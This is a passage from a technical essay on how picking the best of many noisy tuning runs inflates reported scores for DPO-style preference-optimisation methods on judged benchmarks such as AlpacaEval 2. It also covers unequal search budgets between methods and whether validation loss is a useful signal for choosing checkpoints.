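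Candidates in a tuning search may be more alike than the pairs Wang compared, because they start from the same model and learn from much the same data. Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) provide a small check in *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*. They had GPT-4 Turbo list useful skills and write example instructions and answers that combine two of them, then used the examples for supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs. To see how much the choice of examples mattered, they trained Mistral-7B on four separate sets of 1,000. The models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.5%, 28.6%, 29.2% and 28.8%, a standard deviation of 0.7 points. On MT-Bench the standard deviation was 0.09.

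With $r = 0.5$, the formula would predict larger spreads, about 1.1 points and 0.16. The observed values fit an $r$ of about 0.8, but they would also fit if judged scores varied less from prompt to prompt than assumed. Both explanations give the same selection bias, which depends on $s$ and $r$ only through the product $s\sqrt{1-r}$. If that product is 0.7, choosing among ten candidates would give a bias of about 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. Four runs are too few to estimate this bias precisely, and some of their spread may come from real differences in quality.

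### Real differences between configurations make the bias smaller

So far we have assumed that all the configurations are equally good, which gives the most inflation for a given amount of noise. If one is far better than the rest, it will be chosen with or without luck, so the fact that it was chosen doesn't suggest that its score was lucky.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers real differences too. Suppose the true scores are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, and write $e = s\sqrt{1-r}$ for the part of the error that differs between candidates. The observed scores then have a spread of $\sqrt{\tau^2 + e^2}$, so the winner leads the average candidate by about $E(k)$ times that amount. The share of the lead due to luck is $e^2/(\tau^2 + e^2)$. Multiplying the two gives

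$$\text{selection bias} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + e^2}}\;E(k).$$

When $\tau$ is zero, this is the earlier formula. In the AlpacaEval 2 example with ten candidates and $r = 0.5$, the bias falls from 1.6 points to 1.2 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, to 0.8 if the standard deviation is 2 points, and to 0.3 if it is 5 points.

In Meng and colleagues' learning-rate experiments, the three AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were so far apart that chance is very unlikely to have changed their order, but those for Gemma-2-9B-it were close enough that chance could have decided which learning rate scored highest.

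A few failed runs can make the formula too optimistic. If three of ten configurations collapse, $\tau$ looks large, but the winner still comes from the other seven, which may be nearly equal. Hu and Tang ran into this problem when occasional disastrous candidates gave the true scores a long lower tail, and the normal model overestimated how reliable the winner's lead was.

They tested their model on systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen language model wrote four new versions of its instructions for a classification or maths task, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items that played no part in the selection. Among 72 first-round rewrites that the system accepted, the selection set exaggerated the gain as follows:

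| Items in the selection set | Average exaggeration, observed | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The predictions were fairly accurate on average, but were sometimes off by several points for individual models and tasks. Reusing the same items for further rounds increased the inflation. By the end, the selection-set score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. AlpacaEval 2 has about three times as many prompts as the largest of these sets, and a single grid search reuses them less, so the bias should be smaller there.

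The predictions in the table also account for a bias that can arise with a single candidate, because the system keeps a change only when its score beats the current one. Suppose a DPO variant is truly one point worse than DPO, and the measured difference between them has a standard error of one point. The variant will come out ahead about 16% of the time, and its apparent lead in those cases will average about half a point. If researchers write up only the variants that beat DPO, some published leads will belong to variants that are actually worse, even if nobody tuned anything.

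### How much luck there is at the top of the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard

The top score on a public leaderboard is also the best of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 with 208 models. For AlpacaEval 2, they drew 412 prompts at random from the 805, allowing repeats, ranked all the models on that draw and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down to match the full number of prompts.

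The estimated inflation for AlpacaEval 2 was 0.54 points, and correcting for it lowers the top score from 77.83% to 77.29%. If 208 equally good models had independent errors, the inflation would be about 4 points. It is much smaller because most of the models are far behind the leader, and only the top three were too close for Xu and colleagues to separate clearly.

Luck inflated the top scores more on smaller benchmarks. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50 tasks, the adjustment was 3.86 points. MT-Bench was not among the 14 benchmarks, but it is also small, with 80 questions. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

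The 0.54-point estimate covers only the choice among finished entries. Xu and colleagues treated each model's answers and the judge's verdicts as fixed, so it excludes any tuning developers did on AlpacaEval 2 before submitting. A developer who picked the best of ten near-equal checkpoints on those prompts would have added further bias.

### Lucky prompts and lucky training runs

The random training seed also affects a model's score. A lucky seed affects the paper's claim differently than a lucky set of prompts does.

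If researchers train with five seeds and the third scores best, its advantage may come from the particular prompts, in which case it will disappear on a fresh evaluation set. The third run may instead have produced a better model. Its advantage will then hold on fresh prompts, anyone who downloads the model will benefit, and its score will contain no selection bias by the definition used here. But a paper about a DPO variant makes a claim about the method, and other researchers who train with the method should expect an average run. To remove luck with the seed, the original researchers would have to train again and report the average.

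Randomness in how models generate answers is a third source of noise. Wang found that this noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions in comparisons between two models. Researchers can easily reduce it by sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores.

Rerunning a model on the same benchmark never shows the noise from the choice of prompts, since the prompts stay the same. A score can therefore vary little across seeds and still be imprecise. Researchers also can't assume that noise from training seeds is always smaller than noise from the choice of prompts. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On nq, a question-answering test, more pairs of models differed significantly than chance in the questions would produce, while on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fewer did. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for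 DPO variants on the judge benchmarks.

### Fifteen checkpoints and three ways to choose one

Kaur and colleagues report one of the few direct comparisons between choosing on separate prompts and choosing on AlpacaEval 2 itself. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 4,000 of their examples for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each one. To choose among them, they set aside 100 examples from their own dataset, had each checkpoint answer those instructions and used AlpacaEval 2's judge to compare the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. They selected the checkpoint with the highest length-controlled win rate. They also scored all 15 on AlpacaEval 2, so we can see what other rules would have chosen:

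| Rule for choosing | Epoch | Win rate on the 100 held-out prompts | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest win rate on the held-out prompts | 11 | 52.8% | 29.77% |
| Highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 15 | 44.1% | 30.84% |
| Lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out examples | 2 | 20.4% | 16.5% |

Choosing on the benchmark would have raised the reported score by 1.07 points. The much lower figure of 16.5% comes from choosing by loss, which measures how well a model predicts the reference answers, so it doesn't show how much using separate prompts lowers the score.

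Some of the 1.07 points may be a real difference in quality, but most of it looks like noise. From epoch 7 onwards, the checkpoints' AlpacaEval 2 scores ranged from 28.1% to 30.8% with no clear trend, averaging 29.7%. Epoch 15 scored 1.2 points above this average, and epoch 11 was almost exactly on it. For nine equally good candidates with $r = 0.8$, the formula gives a bias of about 1.1 points.

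The same effect is larger in the held-out scores. Epoch 11 scored 8.5 points above the average of epochs 7 to 15 on the 100 held-out prompts, but only 0.1 points above it on AlpacaEval 2. With so few prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so much of that lead was probably luck. The two sets also contain different kinds of prompts, which may explain part of the drop. The held-out prompts were enough for Kaur and colleagues to avoid the weak early checkpoints, but were little help in finding the best of the later ones.

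This is one supervised fine-tuning run, and checkpoints from preference optimisation may behave differently. A DPO run that degrades quickly would have fewer near-equal checkpoints, so luck would affect the choice less. The best 1.5-Pints epochs scored 0.12 and 0.18 points above their epoch averages on MT-Bench, about what the formula gives for five equal candidates with $r$ between 0.5 and 0.8.

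### A configuration that suits one judge

Kaur and colleagues also show how a choice can depend on the judge. They had trained Mistral-7B on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, and they had Claude 3 Opus regrade the three models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts:

| Training examples | Length-controlled win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.48% | 38.50% |
| 2,000 | **31.57%** | 38.29% |
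| 4,000 | 29.77% | **44.16%** |

A researcher tuning the amount of training data with GPT-4 as judge would choose 2,000 examples, but with Claude as judge that model comes last of the three candidates. GPT-4 scores it only 1.8 points above the model trained on 4,000 examples, which could be noise, while Claude scores it nearly 6 points below. Kaur and colleagues say that the two judges generally agree on rankings. That is fair for all six models they tested, some of them much weaker, but less true of the three that a tuning search would have to choose between.

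The selection-bias formula cannot predict a disagreement like this, because it treats each judge's average verdict as the true score and so would give a small bias for either choice. The effect could be large. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, raw win rate differed by 41 points between concise and detailed answers. A search that happened to vary answer length could find a similar gain in raw win rate, and that gain would persist on any number of fresh prompts with the same judge.

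### Other fields reused their test sets and kept their rankings

Image classification gives some reason to worry less. Researchers tuned models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for about a decade before Recht and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures closely. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy generally fell on the new images, but the models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. If years of tuning had mostly produced lucky scores, the newer models should have lost their lead.

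Mania and colleagues attribute part of this to the similarity between models. In pairwise comparisons of 66 ImageNet classifiers, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their errors had been independent. At the models' average accuracy, this corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.6. Models from a large random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10 were also very similar, which limited the overfitting. The same argument should apply to DPO variants trained from one SFT model.

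Machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle offer another test. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data while they work, and a private part decides the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) examined a contest on predicting photo quality with about 1,800 submissions. The 50 best did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the opposite of what overfitting would cause. The 3,600 public examples were probably a little harder.

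Other contests went less smoothly. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson with nearly 2,000 participants. When the private scores came out, the winner's lead was solid, but the top ten changed somewhat and the team in first place on the public leaderboard fell to eighth. That team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, much as a researcher might tune beta on AlpacaEval 2. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, but they were chosen for those gaps, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

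A closer case is the leaderboard for MS MARCO, where systems rank documents for search queries. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the best system on 5,793 public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private ones, depending on the measure. With so few private queries, the drop in rank may just be noise.

The reassuring evidence may apply less well to judged text. Similarity between models should help there too, but the test sets are far smaller. The standard error of a model's accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 images is about 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 for a win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The ImageNet models also spanned years of progress, while a DPO variant may lead its rivals by only a point or two. A ranking method that is reliable when the gaps between models are many times the noise can be fragile when the gaps are about as large as the noise.

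The number of possible answers also affects how much a score is inflated. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, found little concrete evidence of serious overfitting in popular benchmarks with many classes. They proved that more classes make it harder to exploit a test set by submitting models and watching their scores. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a pairwise verdict has essentially two outcomes, so judged comparisons get little of this protection. But their proof concerns deliberate attacks, which are much more aggressive than an ordinary search over ten configurations.

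None of these studies tests whether tuning can fit a model to one judge's biases, such as a bias towards longer answers. The new ImageNet images had the same kinds of labels as the old ones, and a classifier cannot raise its accuracy by giving a longer answer.

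## What happens when the new method gets more search than the baseline?

Researchers who tune on AlpacaEval 2 and then report AlpacaEval 2 scores can reasonably argue that they treated every method the same way, and that a ranking depends only on the differences between scores. If luck adds two points to both DPO's score and the competing method's, the gap between them does not change.

The selection-bias formula shows when this defence works. Suppose method A gets $k_A$ configurations, and let $e_A$ be the standard deviation of the part of the error that differs between them. Define $k_B$ and $e_B$ in the same way for method B. If all the configurations of a method are equally good, the expected error in A's lead over B is

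$$e_A\,E(k_A) - e_B\,E(k_B).$$

On average, luck favours neither method when both have the same number of configurations and equally noisy scores. Otherwise it favours the method with more trials or more noise. Real differences between configurations can matter much more than luck. One method's search range may be wide or well placed enough to include a good configuration, while the other's includes none of the settings that work well for it.

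Noise differs a little between methods even on the same prompts, because a win rate has a larger standard error the closer it is to 50%. For the Mistral-Base setting, Meng and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.0 points for DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 points for SimPO's. If each method had twelve trials with independent errors, this difference would add only 0.3 points to SimPO's lead. Methods usually differ more in their number of trials than in their noise.

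### Counting the configurations

Multiplying the number of values listed for each hyperparameter gives the size of a method's grid. Xiao and colleagues followed SimPO's search ranges when they tuned the rivals of SimPER. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, did much the same for a method that extends SimPO, but gave SimPO a longer list of betas. All three papers list four learning rates, so the full grids are:

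| Method | Meng and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, CPO, KTO (each) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| IPO | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| ORPO | 16 | – | 16 |
| RRHF | 16 | – | – |
| R-DPO | 48 | – | 48 |
| SLiC-HF | 64 | 64 | – |
| SimPO | 48 | 48 | 96 |
| SimPER | – | 4 | – |
| AlphaDPO | – | – | 96 |

Running every combination in the SimPO paper's grids would take 244 training runs for each starting model, or 976 for all four settings, but the researchers may have run fewer. Tuning one hyperparameter at a time would take at most 12 runs for SimPO and 7 for DPO, a much smaller imbalance than the 48 to 12 in the full grids.

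The method with the largest hyperparameter grid doesn't always score highest. In the SimPO paper, SLiC-HF has 64 possible configurations, more than SimPO, but its length-controlled win rate is below DPO's in all four settings.

### How much 36 extra trials are worth

If Meng and colleagues ran every combination and chose by AlpacaEval 2 score, the best of 48 equally good configurations would score 3.4 points too high on average, compared with 2.4 for the best of 12. These figures assume a standard error of 1.5 points and independent errors. The 36 extra trials therefore add about 0.9 points, or about 0.6 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

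SimPO leads DPO by 6.4 points in Mistral-Base (21.5% to 15.1%), far too much for this kind of luck to explain. Even if luck added nothing to DPO's score and the full 3.4 points to SimPO's, SimPO would still be three points ahead. Luck alone would produce the whole lead over 12 DPO trials only if SimPO were tried with roughly 300 million configurations.

R-DPO provides a second check because its listed grid is as large as SimPO's. SimPO beats R-DPO by 3.6 to 4.8 points in the four settings.

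SimPO's grid is so large mainly because of the margin gamma, which also contributes a lot to its score. Without it, SimPO's lead over DPO in Mistral-Base shrinks to 1.7 points. Length normalisation matters too. When Meng and colleagues divided DPO's log-ratios by response length, its score in that setting rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost matching SimPO without using a margin. In Mistral-Instruct, however, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8% to 21.7%.

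Other leads in the same paper are small enough for the choice of run to matter. In the Llama-3-Instruct setting, SimPO beats DPO on Arena-Hard by 1.2 points, 33.8% to 32.6%. The published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about one point, so the extra trials could account for up to half of this lead if runs were chosen by their Arena-Hard scores. If they were chosen by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, selection would have raised the Arena-Hard scores much less, because most of the luck in a score comes from the benchmark's particular prompts.

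The Gemma-2-9B-it comparison is even closer on Arena-Hard, where DPO scored 58.9% and SimPO scored 58.3%, 59.1% and 58.3% at its three learning rates. Reporting the best of the three puts SimPO ahead by 0.2 points, but either of the others would have put DPO ahead by 0.6. The choice doesn't change the ranking on AlpacaEval 2, where all three SimPO models beat DPO's 67.8% by at least 3.2 points.

### Equal grids over different ranges

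AlphaDPO keeps SimPO's loss but gives each preference pair its own margin. In the notation used for SimPO, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AlphaDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_\theta(y_w) - m_\theta(y_l)\,] - \gamma - \alpha M^*\big).$$

Wu and colleagues compute $M^*$ by rescaling DPO's reward gap, $\beta[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)]$, to have mean zero and standard deviation one over the training data. They treat it as a constant in each update. A pair on which the model has already moved further than average in the preferred direction gets a larger margin. When alpha is zero, the loss is the same as SimPO's.

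A new method that contains the old one as a special case has an advantage in any search. Even if alpha had no effect, a researcher who trained SimPO once with its known hyperparameters, then tried four values of alpha with the same hyperparameters, would on average see the best AlphaDPO run beat SimPO by up to 1.5 points. Wu and colleagues list 96 configurations for each method, which should guard against this. In their four experimental settings, AlphaDPO leads SimPO by 2.8, 2.1, 3.1 and 1.0 points on length-controlled win rate. If the budgets were equal and the scores equally noisy, extra trials explain none of these leads, although the 1.0-point lead is small enough to be noise.

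But the two grids cover different ranges. SimPO's betas are 2, 4, 6 and 8, while AlphaDPO's are 2.5 and 10. In two of the four settings, the chosen AlphaDPO model uses a beta of 10, which is outside SimPO's listed range. One of these is the second version of Llama-3-Instruct, where Meng and colleagues had used a beta of 10 for SimPO. So SimPO may have had just as many trials but a lower chance of finding a good value. The scores don't clearly show this disadvantage, because SimPO got 55.6% in that setting, more than the 53.7% in its own paper.

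The listed grid also cannot be AlphaDPO's whole search. Its gammas are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but the final models use 0.15, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. It also omits 6e-7, the learning rate chosen for Mistral-Instruct. If Wu and colleagues ran another 96 configurations that they did not list, luck would add only about 0.4 points, because the formula grows slowly with the number of configurations. Trying values between the listed ones could help more by finding a truly better model.

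Researchers can search over the form of a loss as well as its hyperparameters. Wu and colleagues tested three other ways of setting the margin for each pair. In the second Llama-3-Instruct setting, one of these scored 57.2%, compared with 58.7% for the published form. They present these runs as ablations, which change one part of a method to see whether it matters. If they had used these scores to choose the published form, the choice of margin would have been another hyperparameter with four values, and the grid count would not include it.

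Even nearly the same grid can produce baselines of very different strength. Wu and colleagues searched the same three DPO betas as Meng and colleagues and nearly the same learning rates, but their DPO model scored 20.3% in Mistral-Instruct, against 26.8% in the SimPO paper. SimPO's own score differed by less, 30.2% against 32.1%, so its lead over DPO was 9.9 points in Wu and colleagues' paper and 5.3 in the SimPO paper. Wu and colleagues say they had to rerun SimPO because the starting models had been updated, which may account for part of the difference. The 4.6-point change in the lead is about five times the gain from the extra trials in the SimPO grid.

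### Adding a hyperparameter to DPO

Many variants add a term to DPO's loss, and each value of the new coefficient adds another copy of the DPO grid. A recent example comes from Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, it leaves more for responses that never appeared in the training data, so their variant, N-DPO, penalises changes in the pair's total:

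$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2.$$

Here $\bar\pi(y)$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The penalty is zero when the total is the same as in the reference model, and lambda sets its strength.

Suppose DPO is tuned over three betas, and N-DPO over the same three betas at each of five lambdas. At one learning rate, DPO gets 3 configurations and N-DPO gets 15, which can give N-DPO an advantage of up to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. With four learning rates, the counts are 12 and 60, and the advantage falls to 1.0 point. The five-to-one ratio matters less when both searches are large because most of the gain from luck comes in the first few trials.

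Im and colleagues report a relative increase of more than 20% in AlpacaEval 2 scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From a starting score of 25%, that would be at least five points, more than either figure. N-DPO also divides DPO's log-ratios by response length, so a gain over plain DPO could come from that change as well as the penalty. A comparison with length-normalised DPO can separate the two effects, which searching more values of lambda cannot do.

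### Baselines run at copied settings

A baseline gets the least search when researchers copy its settings from another paper and train it once. Its score then has no selection bias from their benchmark, so all the bias in the new method's score is added to the reported lead. With the same standard error of 1.5 points, picking the best of 12 trials of the new method inflates its lead over a single baseline run by up to 2.4 points, and picking the best of 48 inflates it by up to 3.4. Giving the baseline 12 trials too removes most of this advantage, even if the new method still gets 48.

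A baseline can look too strong when a paper copies its score instead of retraining the model with the same settings, as with DICE's starting score. Retraining removes the luck of the original run, though some luck from the prompts may remain.

A bad setting can hurt a baseline far more than having fewer trials. Halving SimPO's learning rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.1 points. Copying a baseline's settings from another paper is therefore risky, even if that paper tuned them well, because good settings often don't transfer between datasets.

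Unusually, Xiao and colleagues list a smaller search for their new method than for the baseline, with only four learning rates for SimPER and 48 configurations for SimPO. If they chose both by benchmark score, the larger search would give SimPO an advantage of up to 1.8 points by chance, so correcting for it would increase SimPER's lead. This makes their positive results more convincing, at least if we count only the listed search. Any other loss functions they tried before settling on SimPER's would also count towards its search budget.

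### How the best score grows with the budget

A comparison at one budget can hide how much each method depends on tuning. Researchers can show this with a curve of the expected best score against the number of trials. Suppose method A's configurations have an average score of 20% and a standard deviation of 1 point, while method B's average 18% with a standard deviation of 3. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution and contain no measurement error. The expected best scores are then:

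| Trials for each method | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **20.0%** | 18.0% |
| 3 | **20.8%** | 20.5% |
| 4 | 21.0% | **21.1%** |
| 12 | 21.6% | **22.9%** |
| 48 | 22.2% | **24.7%** |

Suppose a baseline, A, is better than a new method, B, when each gets three runs or fewer, but B is better when each gets more. With unequal budgets, a paper's table can support either method. A with 48 runs beats B with 4, and B with 48 beats A with 4 by even more. A paper that gives both methods 48 runs is fair, but its result may not help a reader who plans to train once.

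Researchers can estimate such a curve without any extra training. They take all the runs they have finished, find the best score in every possible group of $k$ runs, and average those best scores. The three learning rates that Meng and colleagues reported for each of two starting models give a very short version:

| SimPO runs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7% | 71.7% |
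| 2 | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 72.4% |
| DPO's reported score | 48.2% | 67.8% |

On Llama 3, someone who tried one of these SimPO learning rates at random would on average do worse than the reported DPO model, but someone who tried two and kept the better one would do better. On Gemma 2, SimPO beats DPO with a single run. The DPO scores may also come from a search, so a fair comparison would need a curve for DPO too. The Llama 3 runs also used a beta and gamma that the researchers had already found to work well, so someone starting from nothing would need more trials.

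These curves use observed scores, so when many runs are nearly equal, the curves also rise by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the best run in each group on a selection set and plotting its score on a separate test set.

### More tuning for the method that worked first

Budgets can also become unequal without anyone planning it. Researchers try several methods once or twice, see that one looks promising, and spend the rest of their time on it. In 2024, for example, the Allen Institute for AI was developing Tülu 3, an open family of language models, and tuned length-normalised DPO further after it beat the starting checkpoint. The reported scores for that method range from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the settings.

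That 10.5-point range suggests that a first attempt can easily mislead. A rival method tried at one or two settings might have scored near the bottom of its own range. Following up what worked was a sensible way to build a good model with limited computing time. But the resulting table can't show that length-normalised DPO is the best method, because the others were not tuned as much.

If three equally good methods are each trained once and the top scorer gets five more runs, its best score is the highest of eight random draws, because it already had the best of the first three. The runner-up keeps its only score, the middle one of the first three, which is on average no better than a typical run. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the favoured method ends up about 4.3 points ahead of the runner-up on average.

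When a new method gets five more tuning runs than the baseline, part of its lead is a real improvement, because the extra runs find better settings. Giving the baseline five more runs as well would remove most of the lead.

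## Why not choose by validation loss or another cheap signal?

Researchers who want to keep AlpacaEval 2 out of their tuning could instead choose by validation loss, which is the training loss measured on preference pairs that the model did not train on. It takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate new responses and no judge has to compare them. It also uses none of the benchmark's prompts, so the selection would not bias the chosen model's score. However, the model with the lowest loss often doesn't write the best answers.

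### The same model has a different loss at each beta

DPO multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios by beta before computing the loss, so changing beta changes the loss even if the model stays the same. Suppose the winner's log-ratio is 15 above the loser's on some held-out pairs and 15 below it on the rest. The average loss is then:

| Pairs in the right order | Loss at beta 0.01 | Loss at beta 0.1 |
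|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.65 | **0.50** |
| 60% | **0.68** | 0.80 |

Each row describes a single model, whose answers don't depend on the beta we put into the formula. The larger beta lowers the loss in the first row and raises it in the second, because it magnifies both correct and incorrect orderings. A difference in loss between two betas may therefore have nothing to do with the answers.

For a given model, a larger gamma in SimPO raises the loss on every pair, so selecting gamma by validation loss would tend to favour zero, which lowered SimPO's scores on AlpacaEval 2.

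Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, avoids the problem with beta because multiplying both rewards by the same positive number doesn't change their order. But like the loss, it measures how the model rates existing responses, while a judge benchmark scores the responses the model writes.

### Why a lower loss can come with worse answers

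Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, showed how far the loss can fall without changing which response the model finds more probable. Suppose the reference model gives the losing response a log-probability $c$ higher than the winner's. Training has to close that gap before the winner becomes the more probable of the two. At the point where they are level, the term inside DPO's logistic function is $\beta c$, so the model has the right order only if

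$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c).$$

With a beta of 0.1 and a gap of 20, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.69 to 0.13 before the model puts the two responses in the right order. With a gap of 50, it must fall below 0.007. In an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, a small open research model, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that began in the wrong order were in the right order by the time validation loss reached its minimum.

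Chen, Malladi and colleagues also used AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge to score 500 responses from checkpoints of a Pythia 2.8B run. Early in training, the win rate rose with the share of preference pairs the model ranked correctly. Later, the win rate fell while that share kept rising and the test loss kept falling, so stopping at the lowest loss would have been too late. They suspect that pushing the probabilities of the two responses in a pair too far apart damages writing abilities the model learned in pretraining.

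In a larger experiment, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*) found little connection at any stage. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven betas each, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Among models of the same size, neither loss nor reward accuracy was clearly related to win rate. With IPO, reward accuracy seemed weakly related to win rate when they pooled all the sizes, but only because larger models did better on both.

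The lowest validation loss can also come too early. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), validation loss reached its minimum near step 600 for all three versions of an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps), but two of them were most accurate on their tasks at the final checkpoint, step 1,396. For the paper's DPO runs, the researchers chose checkpoints by accuracy on development tasks instead. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also reports DPO runs in which a higher validation loss went with a better win rate. Researchers therefore can't correct for the problem by always stopping a little before or after the minimum.

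### Other numbers from the training log

Some researchers choose checkpoints by signals other than validation loss that also take little compute. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains on one source of preference data after another. After each source, it keeps the checkpoint that raised the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one on the largest share of validation pairs. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) runs DPO on responses sampled from the model during training and chooses the checkpoint with the largest average reward margin. Winning and losing responses became almost indistinguishable later in training, so using the margin helped the researchers stop before the model's responses lost their variety.

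Another candidate is the average reward of the winning response. If it is negative, training has made good responses less probable than they were under the reference model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks, and found that a positive reward for the winner was a better guide to good checkpoints than reward margin or accuracy. But in the summarisation experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, win rates improved as this reward became more negative, and fell only after it passed a certain point. Requiring a positive reward would have rejected some of their best models. The results may differ because a customer-service agent often has only one correct action, while a post has many good summaries, so making one of them less probable does little harm.

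Signals that take little compute are especially risky for comparing methods that get their training data in different ways. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares training on fixed pairs with training on responses that the model generates as it trains. The models trained on fixed pairs ordered 60% to 70% of preference pairs correctly, and the others generally less than 50%. Selecting by this reward accuracy would have favoured the fixed-pair models, although the others wrote better responses.

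*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a signal that needs no answer key on questions with short answers, namely how well a checkpoint's answers agree with those of the other checkpoints. This signal would be hard to use on AlpacaEval because chat models rarely produce the same paragraph-length answer twice.

### Seventy DPO configurations compared

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of these signals for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained models from Qwen3, an open family from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tuned the learning rate and beta together, trying 10 to 18 configurations at each size and 70 in all. At every size, they tried the nine combinations of learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6 with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Each run made one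 pass through about 259,000 preference pairs from the public Dolci dataset, and they measured validation loss on another 1,300.

They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks scored by a judge: AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard v2.0, and an Elo rating based on comparisons with other chatbots. The other seven, including GSM8K and HellaSwag, are static and need no judge. Two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately judged the same chat responses, and the main results use Qwen's judgments.

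At 4B, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, which corresponds to a 73.3% chance of winning. The worst configurations scored below the SFT model, so a bad choice could be worse than skipping DPO.

To measure the cost of a bad choice, Mahadik and colleagues put the benchmark scores on a common scale, averaged them and computed

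$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}.$$

Regret is 0 if choosing by the signal gives the best configuration and 1 if it gives the worst. Choosing by lowest validation loss gave a mean regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the static ones and 0.53 on all eleven. If the scores were spread evenly between best and worst, choosing at random would give about 0.5. At 0.6B, the configuration with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

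Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Pooled over all five sizes, the correlation between lower loss and better scores was only 0.18 for chat, 0.10 for static benchmarks and 0.14 for all of them. To see whether beta was to blame, Mahadik and colleagues also compared learning rates separately at each beta:

| Qwen3 size | Lower loss, all configurations | Lower loss, same beta | Reward accuracy on training pairs, same beta |
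|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

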